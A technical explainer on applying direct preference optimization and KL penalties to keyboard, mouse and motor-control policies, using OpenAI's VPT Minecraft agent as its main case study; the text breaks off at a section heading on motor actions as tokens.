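# Direct preference optimization and KL-regularized tuning for keyboard, mouse and continuous control actions

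## How DPO and KL penalties work, and what they need from a policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on comparisons. A person or another model marks the better of two outputs, and training raises its probability relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict human judgements, then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gives to the main model's outputs. RLHF uses a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, a training term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier, frozen copy. DPO includes this penalty implicitly in its loss function.

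DPO and KL penalties were refined on language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A model that plays a game or moves a robot arm instead outputs key presses, mouse movements, joystick positions or joint motions. Whether the two techniques still work there depends on a few assumptions that text satisfies almost automatically. The derivation of DPO shows where each assumption is needed.

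### Policies, trajectories and preference pairs

A policy is a model that gives a probability distribution over actions, given what the agent has observed. In a first-person video game, for example, the policy takes in recent screen images and outputs a probability for each combination of keys and mouse movement. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt at a task, such as walking around a pillar to reach a door. Suppose the character walks directly around the pillar in one attempt and scrapes along it for several seconds in another. A rater can mark the first trajectory as preferred and the second as dispreferred, and the two labeled trajectories form a preference pair.

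Such policies usually begin as imitators. In behaviour cloning, developers collect recordings of people playing and adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ to maximize

$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

the log-likelihood of each recorded action $a_t$ given $s_t$, what the player had observed by step $t$. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on good answers is the same procedure with tokens as actions. Cloning reproduces whatever the recordings contain, scraped pillars included, and it needs somebody who can demonstrate the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one: people struggle to demonstrate its movements but can still recognize good ones. Comparisons help with both problems. Developers therefore often clone first and tune on preferences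 afterwards, with a frozen copy of the cloned policy as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

### From a comparison to a reward

The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every item has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of a rater choosing item $y_1$ over item $y_2$ in situation $x$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

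$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives the option with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess Elo ratings, where the gap in points is used to predict who wins. They applied the model to short clips of Atari games and simulated robots by adding up the reward over each clip. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

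RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons and then looks for the policy that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

$\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

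### Deriving the DPO loss

The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's own outputs, so the whole objective fits under one expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator on the right does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

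$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective equals $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The normalizer $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the KL divergence. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

This optimum is a reweighted copy of the reference. If one response's reward exceeds another's by $\beta$, its odds against the other rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, from their value under the reference. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, however high its reward. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, concludes that this kind of training explores only within what the reference already supports.

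Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for text, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. DPO avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The fraction's logarithm is the log-ratio: the log-probability of the item under the tuned policy minus that under the reference. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same $x$, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ enters twice with opposite signs and drops out. Write $y_w$ for the preferred item and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one. The margin is the log-ratio of the preferred item minus that of the dispreferred item,

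$$m_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown optimum. Maximum likelihood on the recorded choices then gives the DPO loss and its gradient:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m_\theta)\big], \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

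Each training step raises the preferred item's log-probability and lowers the dispreferred item's. The weight $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$ is one half at the start, when the policy equals the reference. It approaches 1 for pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong and 0 for pairs that it already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make a language model degenerate.

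DPO's results on text were good but not overwhelming. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The models had at most 6 billion parameters. DPO needed neither a separate reward model nor samples drawn from the policy during training.

### A single pair, with numbers

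Suppose the prompt asks how often to water a cactus. The reference policy assigns probability 0.02 to the preferred answer, "Every two or three weeks", and 0.05 to the dispreferred answer, "Every day". Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the margin is zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$.

After some training steps, the tuned model gives the good answer probability 0.03 and the bad one 0.02. The log-ratios are $\log(0.03/0.02) = 0.405$ and $\log(0.02/0.05) = -0.916$, so the margin is 1.32. With $\beta = 0.1$, one of the values used in the original experiments, the implied chance that a rater prefers the good answer is $\sigma(0.132) = 53.3\%$, and the loss is 0.629. The loss has fallen only slightly, even though the model now favours the good answer instead of the bad one.

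A small $\beta$ penalizes large changes only weakly. For the implied preference to reach 90%, $\beta m_\theta$ must equal $\log 9 = 2.2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin must therefore reach 22, which means the odds between the two answers must shift by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. The preferred answer can contribute at most $\log(1/0.02) = 3.9$ to the margin, because its probability cannot exceed 1, so at least 18 must come from suppressing the dispreferred answer. The loss would also fall, to 0.616, if the probability of the preferred answer dropped to 0.01 while that of the dispreferred answer dropped to 0.005. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement.

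### From one answer to a trajectory

A game agent does not emit one answer. It acts, the screen changes, and it acts again. The probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ therefore mixes the policy's choices with the environment's responses:

$$\log p_\pi(\tau) = \log \rho(s_0) + \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of starting situations and $P$ gives the environment's transition probabilities, which the game engine or the physical world determines and which developers seldom know. In the log-ratio they cancel, because the tuned policy and the reference face the same environment:

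$$\log \frac{p_{\pi_\theta}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\tau)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The trajectory version of DPO replaces the single log-ratio with this sum for each trajectory in the pair, and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) proves that minimizing the resulting loss optimizes the right objective for text when each token is treated as a separate action, which the cancellation alone does not establish. In the proof, the total reward along a trajectory equals $\beta$ times the summed log-ratio plus $V^*(s_0)$, the best penalized reward obtainable from the starting state. If both trajectories start in the same state, $V^*(s_0)$ cancels as $Z(x)$ did. The proof assumes that each trajectory runs to an end state and that an action fully determines what follows, as it does in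 text, where the next state is the old text plus one token. With random outcomes, the reward includes an additional term for good or bad luck.

In a long trajectory, a single preference label also covers many actions. At 20 actions per second, a ten-second attempt has 200 steps, and raising the probability of every action by just 1% makes the whole trajectory 7.3 times as probable. The label does not identify which of the 200 actions deserved the credit. There is some evidence that DPO can work this out. Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management one, and looked at a DPO-trained model's log-ratio for each token. The log-ratios of the altered words stood out, while the rest stayed similar. This was a qualitative check on text, where an error sits in identifiable words, whereas a clumsy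 walk around a pillar may have no single bad key press.

### Two directions of KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments changes what it penalizes. Suppose the recorded players passed the pillar on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the cloned reference reproduces that split. As tuning moves the policy towards the left, the penalties given by the two argument orders grow at very different rates.

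| Policy: left / right | KL(policy, reference) | KL(reference, policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

KL(policy, reference) averages over the policy's actions, so an option that the policy has dropped contributes nothing. If the reference splits evenly between the left and right routes, the penalty for giving up the right one never exceeds $\log 2 = 0.69$. KL(reference, policy) averages over the reference's actions, and it goes to infinity as the policy's probability of taking an option the reference uses falls to zero. But if the reference goes left 99.9% of the time and tuning produces an even split, KL(policy, reference) is the larger of the two, at 2.76 compared with 0.69. KL(policy, reference) therefore heavily penalizes taking up actions that the reference almost never takes, while KL(reference,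 policy) heavily penalizes abandoning actions that the reference takes often.

Much of the literature calls KL(policy, reference) "reverse" and KL(reference, policy) "forward". *TMPO* (2026), on tuning image-generating models, describes the reverse penalty as mode-seeking, since the policy may settle on one way of doing something, and the forward penalty as mode-covering. Behaviour cloning minimizes the forward divergence from the data to the model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains for supervised fine-tuning of language models, so a cloned player that has seen two routes is pushed to keep both.

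Adding a reward sharpens the contrast. Suppose the reference goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and the reward is 1 for going right and 0 for going left. Under KL(policy, reference), the optimum is the reweighted reference derived above. Under KL(reference, policy), *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives the optimal probability of each option as $\beta \pi_{\text{ref}} / (\lambda - r)$, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. At $\beta = 0.5$, the tuned policy goes right 45% of the time with KL(policy, reference) and 59% with KL(reference, policy). At $\beta = 0.1$, it goes right 99.96% and 91% of the time, respectively. As $\beta$ shrinks, the probability of going left falls exponentially fast under KL(policy, reference), but only roughly in proportion to $\beta$ under KL(reference, policy).

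In experiments with language models, KL(policy, reference) has tended to work better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found this on mathematical reasoning with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because the other direction kept the outputs more random than was useful. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compared directions for a related penalty, between the policy in training and the policy that had produced the samples. The mode-covering direction gave steadier learning but a lower final score. Mathematics problems reward finding one good solution, so the same ranking may not hold for a game agent that needs several routes because one of them may be blocked.

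The two directions also require different samples to measure. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that KL(policy, reference) requires fresh samples from the policy during training, while samples from the reference are enough for KL(reference, policy). Generating a fresh sample from a language model takes some computing time, but reaching the situations that a robot's tuned policy gets into requires running the robot.

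### What text supplies and motor actions may not

Every term in the DPO loss is a log-probability, so DPO needs a policy whose log-probabilities can be computed. A language model gives exact ones because at each step it turns its internal scores into probabilities over a finite vocabulary, and the probability of a sentence is the product over its tokens. Key presses can be handled the same way. Mouse movements and joint angles are continuous, so developers must either divide them into bins and treat each bin as a token, or use a policy that outputs a probability density. A density can exceed 1, which removes the ceiling on the preferred item's log-ratio that appeared in the cactus example. Rafailov and colleagues also caution that their 2024 account of DPO as learning step-by-step values does not generally hold in continuous spaces. Other robot policies produce a motion by refining random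 noise in several steps, and their exact likelihood takes a lot of computation.

DPO also depends on the reference giving reasonable probability to both items, and to whatever else the policy might do. In text, developers arrange this by sampling both answers from the reference. When the data came from some other model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned on the preferred answers, which brings the reference closer to the data. Skipping this is risky. Suppose the reference passes the pillar on either side with equal probability and never steps off a nearby ledge, and the pairs only compare left with right. A policy that goes left 90% of the time and right 10% has a margin of $\log 9$. A policy that goes left 0.9% of the time, right 0.1%, and off the ledge 99% has the same margin and therefore the same DPO loss, although KL(policy, reference) is 0.37 for the first policy and infinite for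 the second.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only if the reference covers every response that any candidate policy might produce, because DPO's loss has no KL term computed on fresh samples from the policy. RLHF includes that term, so the reference needs to cover only the responses of policies close to it. They also tested a hybrid that adds the KL term to DPO, which beat plain DPO at summarizing Reddit posts and stayed closer to the reference.

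Motor policies can fall short here in two ways. First, mistakes carry forward. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) note in *Contrastive Preference Learning* that a policy which strays too far from its data does badly because its actions lead to states unlike any in the data. Second, a cloned continuous policy may be far too certain. Suppose it predicts a mouse movement as a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and tuning shifts only the centre, by one degree. The KL penalty is then $1/(2s^2)$, which is 0.5 when $s$ is one degree and 50 when $s$ is a tenth of a degree. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this by shrinking a cloned policy's variance while holding its average action fixed at a level worth 60% of the best performance. As the variance approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and learning became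 unstable or stalled. DPO has no explicit KL term, but it divides by the same reference probabilities, and an action one degree from the centre of the narrow curve has a density $e^{50}$ times lower than the peak.

Finally, standard DPO needs both items in a pair to start from the same situation, because otherwise the normalizer doesn't cancel. Two answers to one prompt always meet this condition, and a simulator with save states can meet it by replaying a game from the same frame. Not all preference learning needs a shared start. Christiano and colleagues didn't assume they could reset to the same state, and their clips, one to two seconds long, generally began in different states. Their method still worked because it trained an explicit reward model and had no normalizer to cancel. *SP3O* (2026), which has no reward model, also draws the two segments of a pair from different points in different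 trajectories. In standard DPO, different starts leave a term $\beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$ in the preference formula, which the loss omits. If one clip begins two steps from the door and the other behind the pillar, a rater may prefer the clip near the door whatever keys the player pressed, and DPO will then raise the probability of those key presses.

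## VPT: keyboard and mouse in Minecraft, with a KL penalty

In Minecraft, players dig up blocks and combine them into tools. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), mostly at OpenAI, trained a policy to play it with a mouse and keyboard in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, and knew of no earlier published agent that had the game's full human controls. They first trained the policy to imitate human play, then tuned it by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty against the imitation policy. The work predates DPO, and its reward came from a fixed list of items to collect instead of human comparisons, so it is evidence about KL penalties but not about DPO. Its action format is still relevant to DPO, because DPO and KL penalties need the same log-probabilities.

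Web videos show what players did but not which keys they pressed. Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play while software logged their inputs, and used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action at each moment from the video before and after it. On held-out contractor play, the model reached 90.6% accuracy on key presses and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movement. They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of web video, and trained a second model with 0.5 billion parameters to predict those labels from past frames alone. This is the cloned policy, which they call the foundation model. Unlike a language model trained on words that people actually wrote, it learned from inferred actions, so its likelihoods also reflect labelling errors.

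### Twenty buttons and a binned mouse

The policy chooses an action 20 times a second based on the current 128 by 128 pixel screen image and the frames before it. An action consists of the on/off state of 20 buttons plus one mouse movement. Some buttons cancel each other out, such as forward and back, which keep the player in place when held together. The table groups the buttons by which ones are useful to press together.

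| Buttons | Number of buttons | Useful options |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, back | 2 | 3 (either or neither) |
| Left, right | 2 | 3 |
| Sprint, sneak | 2 | 3 |
| Hotbar slots 1–9, which select the item in hand | 9 | 10 |
| Jump, attack, use, drop | 4 | $2^4 = 16$ (any combination) |
| Inventory | 1 | Only on its own |

Mouse movement is relative to the current position. It turns the character's view during normal play and moves a cursor when a menu is open. Dragging a plank into one slot of a crafting grid takes more precision than turning towards a tree, so Baker and colleagues divided each axis into 11 bins that are narrow near zero and wide for large movements, a scheme they call foveated binning. When the policy picks a bin, the game receives the movement at that bin's centre. This spacing improved crafting in preliminary experiments.

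Binning loses some detail, because all large turns within one wide bin become the same turn. But it gives every mouse movement a probability between 0 and 1, which avoids the unbounded densities of continuous policies. Those densities can make a KL penalty grow extremely large when a cloned policy's distribution is too narrow.

### From 127 million combinations to 8,641

The most faithful policy would assign a probability to every possible action. With 20 on/off buttons and 11 bins on each of two axes, that makes

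$$2^{20} \times 11^2 = 126{,}877{,}696$$

combinations, or roughly the $1.2 \times 10^8$ that the paper gives. The model's last layer has 4,096 inputs, so it would need about $5.2 \times 10^{11}$ weights to score them all, around a thousand times as many as the whole model has. Leaving out the useless button combinations reduces the count to

$$3^3 \times 10 \times 2^4 \times 11^2 + 1 = 522{,}721,$$

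where the final 1 is the inventory button. The last layer alone would still be about four times the size of the model.

Baker and colleagues then split the decision in two. One output layer, or head, chooses the buttons and whether the mouse moves at all. A second head chooses among the $11^2 = 121$ mouse movements, and matters only if the first head has chosen to move. The factor of 121 in the first head becomes a factor of 2:

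$$3^3 \times 10 \times 2^4 \times 2 + 1 = 8{,}641.$$

The paper prints 8461, apparently with two digits swapped. The two heads together have 8,762 outputs, which takes about 36 million weights.

Write $k$ for the button combination, $m$ for whether the mouse moves (1 or 0) and $c$ for the mouse bin. The log-probability of an action is then

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \log \pi(k, m \mid s) + m \log \pi(c \mid s).$$

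This calculation is exact and takes little compute, so VPT's policy meets the basic requirement of DPO. The KL divergence between two such policies in a given situation can also be computed exactly, by adding the divergence between their first heads to the divergence between their mouse heads multiplied by the probability of moving the mouse under the policy that comes first in the KL.

### Why separate buttons misstate the distribution

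The team started with a much simpler design that gives each button its own independent probability. This works badly in an example from the paper, where half of all players in some situation move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. The best fit with independent probabilities is to press each of the four buttons with probability 0.5, which gives all 16 combinations probability 1/16. The policy then picks one of the two human actions only 12.5% of the time, and 1 time in 16 it presses nothing, which no player did.

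The log-likelihood of each human action falls from $\log(1/2) = -0.69$ to $\log(1/16) = -2.77$. Preference tuning cannot fully repair this. If a rater likes both human actions and dislikes every mixture, a policy with independent buttons can eliminate the mixtures only by dropping one of the two good actions, while a joint head can keep both.

In practice the difference was smaller than the example suggests. Baker and colleagues compared cloned policies of both kinds and found that they collected and crafted items with fairly similar success. They differed clearly in how often they did nothing. The training data for this comparison contained no frames without input, yet the policy with independent buttons still produced many of them, because each button could be off regardless of the others.

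VPT's split has the same problem to a lesser degree. The first head can learn that players usually move the mouse while attacking, but the mouse head does not take the chosen buttons into account. If half the players step left while looking right and the other half step right while looking left, the policy will sometimes step left while looking left.

### The policy that mostly did nothing

People playing Minecraft often do nothing while they wait for something to finish, pause between actions or get a glass of water. These null actions, with no key down and no mouse movement, make up 35% of human actions. Early cloned policies produced far more, often over 95%. At 20 decisions a second, a person acts about 13 times a second and such a policy about once.

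One plausible mechanism is feedback. The screen often looks much the same after a null action, and in the recordings one idle frame tends to follow another, so a policy that has just paused may be more likely to pause again. A small excess of null actions can then grow, even if the policy predicts human actions well one frame at a time.

Baker and colleagues addressed this by deleting idle frames, those with a null action, from the training data. They compared four versions: no filtering, removal of every null action, removal of runs of at least 3, and removal of runs of at least 21. Filtering generally helped and raised all the crafting rates. Removing runs of 3 or more did slightly better than the other two filters, but the team learned this only after training its largest models with every null action removed.

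Filtering out idle frames also changes which behavior a KL penalty preserves. A reference policy trained without idle frames gives waiting almost no probability, even beside a furnace, where waiting makes sense. VPT's penalty uses KL(reference ‖ agent), which adds little penalty when the agent takes up actions the reference almost never takes, so the agent could relearn to wait.

### Reinforcement learning with a human prior

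The tuning task was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. A player has to chop wood, make planks and a crafting table, build a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, use a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, smelt the ore in a furnace, and use an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The agent earned points for each of these items, from an eighth of a point per log to 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for a diamond pickaxe. One full set was worth 40 points.

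Random exploration is hopeless here. Chopping a single log takes about 60 attack actions in a row, so a policy that attacks with probability one half at each step succeeds with probability $(1/2)^{60}$, or about one in a billion billion. Reinforcement learning usually includes an entropy bonus, a term that rewards the policy for staying random. With $N$ possible actions,

$$H(\pi) = \log N - \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \text{uniform}),$$

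so an entropy bonus is already a KL penalty, with uniformly random actions as the reference. VPT replaces that reference with the cloned policy. As OpenAI argued when announcing the work, imitating people is probably a far better way to explore than pressing random keys.

The added loss is

$$L = \rho\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pt}}, \pi_\theta),$$

where $\pi_{\text{pt}}$ is the frozen pretrained policy, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. Only $\pi_\theta$ changes, so the gradient is $-\rho \sum_a \pi_{\text{pt}}(a \mid s) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. This is the gradient of behaviour cloning, with the frozen policy as the demonstrator. Where the reward gives no reason to prefer one action over another, the penalty pulls the agent back towards what the cloned policy would do.

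The KL penalty was mainly meant to prevent forgetting. The foundation model was trained on video of players smelting iron and might have retained some ability to do it, but an agent that has just started chopping trees gets no reward for that ability. Training changes weights that all the skills share, so the agent can lose its smelting skill long before it first has ore and a furnace to use it on.

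Baker and colleagues found that a large $\rho$ kept the agent from optimizing the reward, while a small one failed to protect its skills. They started $\rho$ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each iteration, which halved it about every 1,390 iterations. This schedule was meant to let the agent eventually move as far from human play as the reward required, but when training stopped after roughly 4,000 iterations, $\rho$ was still about 0.027, or 14% of its initial value.

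### What happened without the penalty

The experiments used a smaller cloned model, with about 248 million parameters, and roughly 1.4 million ten-minute episodes. A run took around six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs. Some runs started from an "early-game" version of the model, which the team had trained further by behavioral cloning on about 3,000 hours of video from the first minutes of new worlds.

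| Starting policy | Added loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Entropy bonus | Almost no reward; never reliably collects logs |
| Foundation model | KL penalty | Reward near 13; mines iron ore and makes furnaces, but fails to smelt iron |
| Early-game model | KL penalty | Reward of 25; makes a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Early-game model | None | Stalls after about 100,000 episodes; collects only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

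The last two rows are the ablation, which removes the KL penalty to see what it contributed. Without the penalty, the agent learned to collect only the four items that the early-game model could already get before any reinforcement learning. With it, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for human players with the same goal. Humans made the diamond pickaxe itself more often, at 12% against the agent's 2.5%.

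The team tuned the learning rate separately for the agent without the KL penalty, because removing a loss term can make other settings unsuitable. At the standard rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, this agent did not even learn to collect logs. The run in the table uses $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the best of the five rates they tried. Baker and colleagues suspect that the penalty also prevents overly large updates early on, when the part of the model that estimates future reward is still untrained. The penalty may therefore have helped both by preserving unused skills and by making faster learning safe, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

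According to the published settings, the run without the KL penalty also had no entropy bonus. The comparison therefore shows that the penalty was much better than using neither, but not how much better it was than an entropy bonus applied to the same cloned model. It also doesn't show that every game agent needs a penalty, and a later agent that played the game Bleeding Edge with a controller did not use one.

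Each of these results comes from a single training run, because repeats would have cost too much. Baker and colleagues argue that deep learning results tend to vary little between runs, and that their sweeps over settings such as dataset size show the overall trends. That argument is weaker for reinforcement learning on a task like this one, where progress may depend on when the agent first happens to smelt an ingot. The ablation result probably holds, because the gap is so large and the agent without the penalty was tried with five learning rates. The exact figure of 2.5% is much less certain. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives similar success rates of about 80%, 20% and 2% for the agent that OpenAI released, but this is the same trained agent, so the agreement doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

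The KL penalty can preserve a skill only if the reference model already has it. The agent that started from the foundation model did not learn to smelt iron even with the penalty, probably because the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the ingredients. The model that played best before reinforcement learning was also not the best starting point for it. After further cloning on videos of contractors building houses, the model made 213 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model and began to make stone tools. After further cloning on early-game videos instead, it made only 2.5 times as many crafting tables and gained no new skills. In a preliminary comparison, reinforcement learning from the house-building model earned reward faster at first, but the early-game model overtook it after 800,000 episodes and showed signs of smelting iron.

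### Whether forgetting is the right explanation

Baker and colleagues inferred forgetting from the stalled run. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested for forgetting more directly in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, using NetHack, a game of randomly generated dungeons. Their starting policy was a clone of a strong rule-based program, and it rarely got past the first level. During tuning, they regularly placed the agent on later levels and measured how well it played there. A KL penalty of the same form as VPT's consistently improved its play on level 4 and raised the overall score from about 5,000 points to more than 10,000. Tuning without protection against forgetting left the agent worse than it started.

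The same penalty failed completely in the video game Montezuma's Revenge and in a sequence of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In both, the pretrained policy had learned only the later stages, so the agent had to learn the opening from scratch while the penalty kept pulling it towards the outputs of a policy that had never trained there. Wołczyk and colleagues got good results by computing the KL on situations stored from pretraining instead of the agent's current ones. With this change, the robot completed all four stages 80% of the time.

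The states in which a penalty applies can therefore matter as much as its strength. VPT's pretraining covered Minecraft from collecting the first log of wood onwards, so it resembles the NetHack case, in which the reference policy is a useful guide in almost every state the agent reaches. A team that has cloned only part of a task shouldn't expect the same benefit.

### Small changes over 12,000 actions

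A ten-minute episode contains $10 \times 60 \times 20 = 12{,}000$ actions, which makes the size of a KL penalty easy to misjudge. The environment's own probabilities cancel, as they did in the trajectory version of DPO, so the KL between two policies' whole trajectories is a sum over steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\pi_\theta}, p_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{12{,}000} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t), \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

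Suppose tuning changes the policy by an average of 0.01 nats per action, where a nat is the unit of KL under natural logarithms. This small change is about enough to shift a choice between two options from 50/50 to 57/43. Over the episode it adds up to 120 nats, so the log-ratio of a trajectory from the tuned policy averages 120. That corresponds to a probability ratio of $e^{120}$, or about $10^{52}$. The same change per token in a 300-token answer from a language model would total 3 nats, a ratio of about 20.

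Subtracting the whole episode's KL from the reward with a coefficient of 0.2 would remove 24 points for 120 nats, nearly all of the 25 that VPT's best agent earned. VPT avoids this by applying its penalty as a separate loss on individual actions. The per-action values do not add up to exactly the formula above, because VPT puts the reference policy first in the KL divergence but measures it in situations reached by the agent in training.

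DPO on whole trajectories has no such separation, because its margin is a difference between two sums. If the log-ratio of a preferred 12,000-action trajectory rises by 0.01 per action and the log-ratio of the dispreferred trajectory stays at zero, the margin is 120. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to $\sigma(-12)$, about 0.000006. The pair then has almost no effect on training, although the policy would behave almost the same at any given moment. A value of $\beta$ that works for paragraphs of text may therefore be far too large for ten minutes of key presses. Using shorter clips reduces the margin in proportion to their length.

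An average of 0.01 nats can also include large local changes. If 1% of the actions each contribute 1 nat and the rest contribute nothing, the total is again 120 nats. VPT's certainty varies widely between decisions. Jucys and colleagues found that when the tuned agent stands in front of a tree, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99%, while its choice of camera movement is much less certain when there are two similar targets. Further tuning can add at most 0.0001 to a preferred trajectory's log-ratio each time an action with probability 0.9999 occurs, so the 60 attacks needed to chop a log can add only about 0.006. Uncertain choices, such as which way to turn, can add much more.

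### How later agents encode the same inputs

In *JARVIS-VLA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to play Minecraft by writing actions as tokens. They reassigned 51 rarely used tokens in the model's vocabulary to buttons and mouse bins. For each action, the model outputs the button tokens first, then one token for vertical mouse movement and one for horizontal. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the mouse movement can depend on the buttons, which VPT's two heads do not allow. An action's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The paper is inconsistent about the number of mouse tokens. Its main text counts 22, plus 29 for the keyboard, but its appendix describes 21 bins on each axis, which would make 42 mouse tokens and 71 tokens in total instead of 51.

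Other agents have stayed closer to VPT. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent that also takes 20 actions a second and has 20 buttons, but with 21 foveated bins per mouse axis, which gives 441 joint mouse movements instead of 121. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) kept the 121 mouse classes but went back to independent buttons, using 23. Their agent, Dreamer 4, practised only inside a learned simulation of the game. Its KL penalty has a fixed weight of 0.3 and puts the tuned policy first. They chose this order to hold the agent more firmly to reasonable behaviour. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of its hour-long test episodes, compared with almost 20% in ten minutes for VPT. This gap is weak evidence about the two penalties or the two ways of encoding buttons, because VPT's agent had practised for more than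 a million episodes in the real game, where Dreamer 4 had never practised.

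## Motor actions as tokens: Gato, RT-2 and later tokenizers

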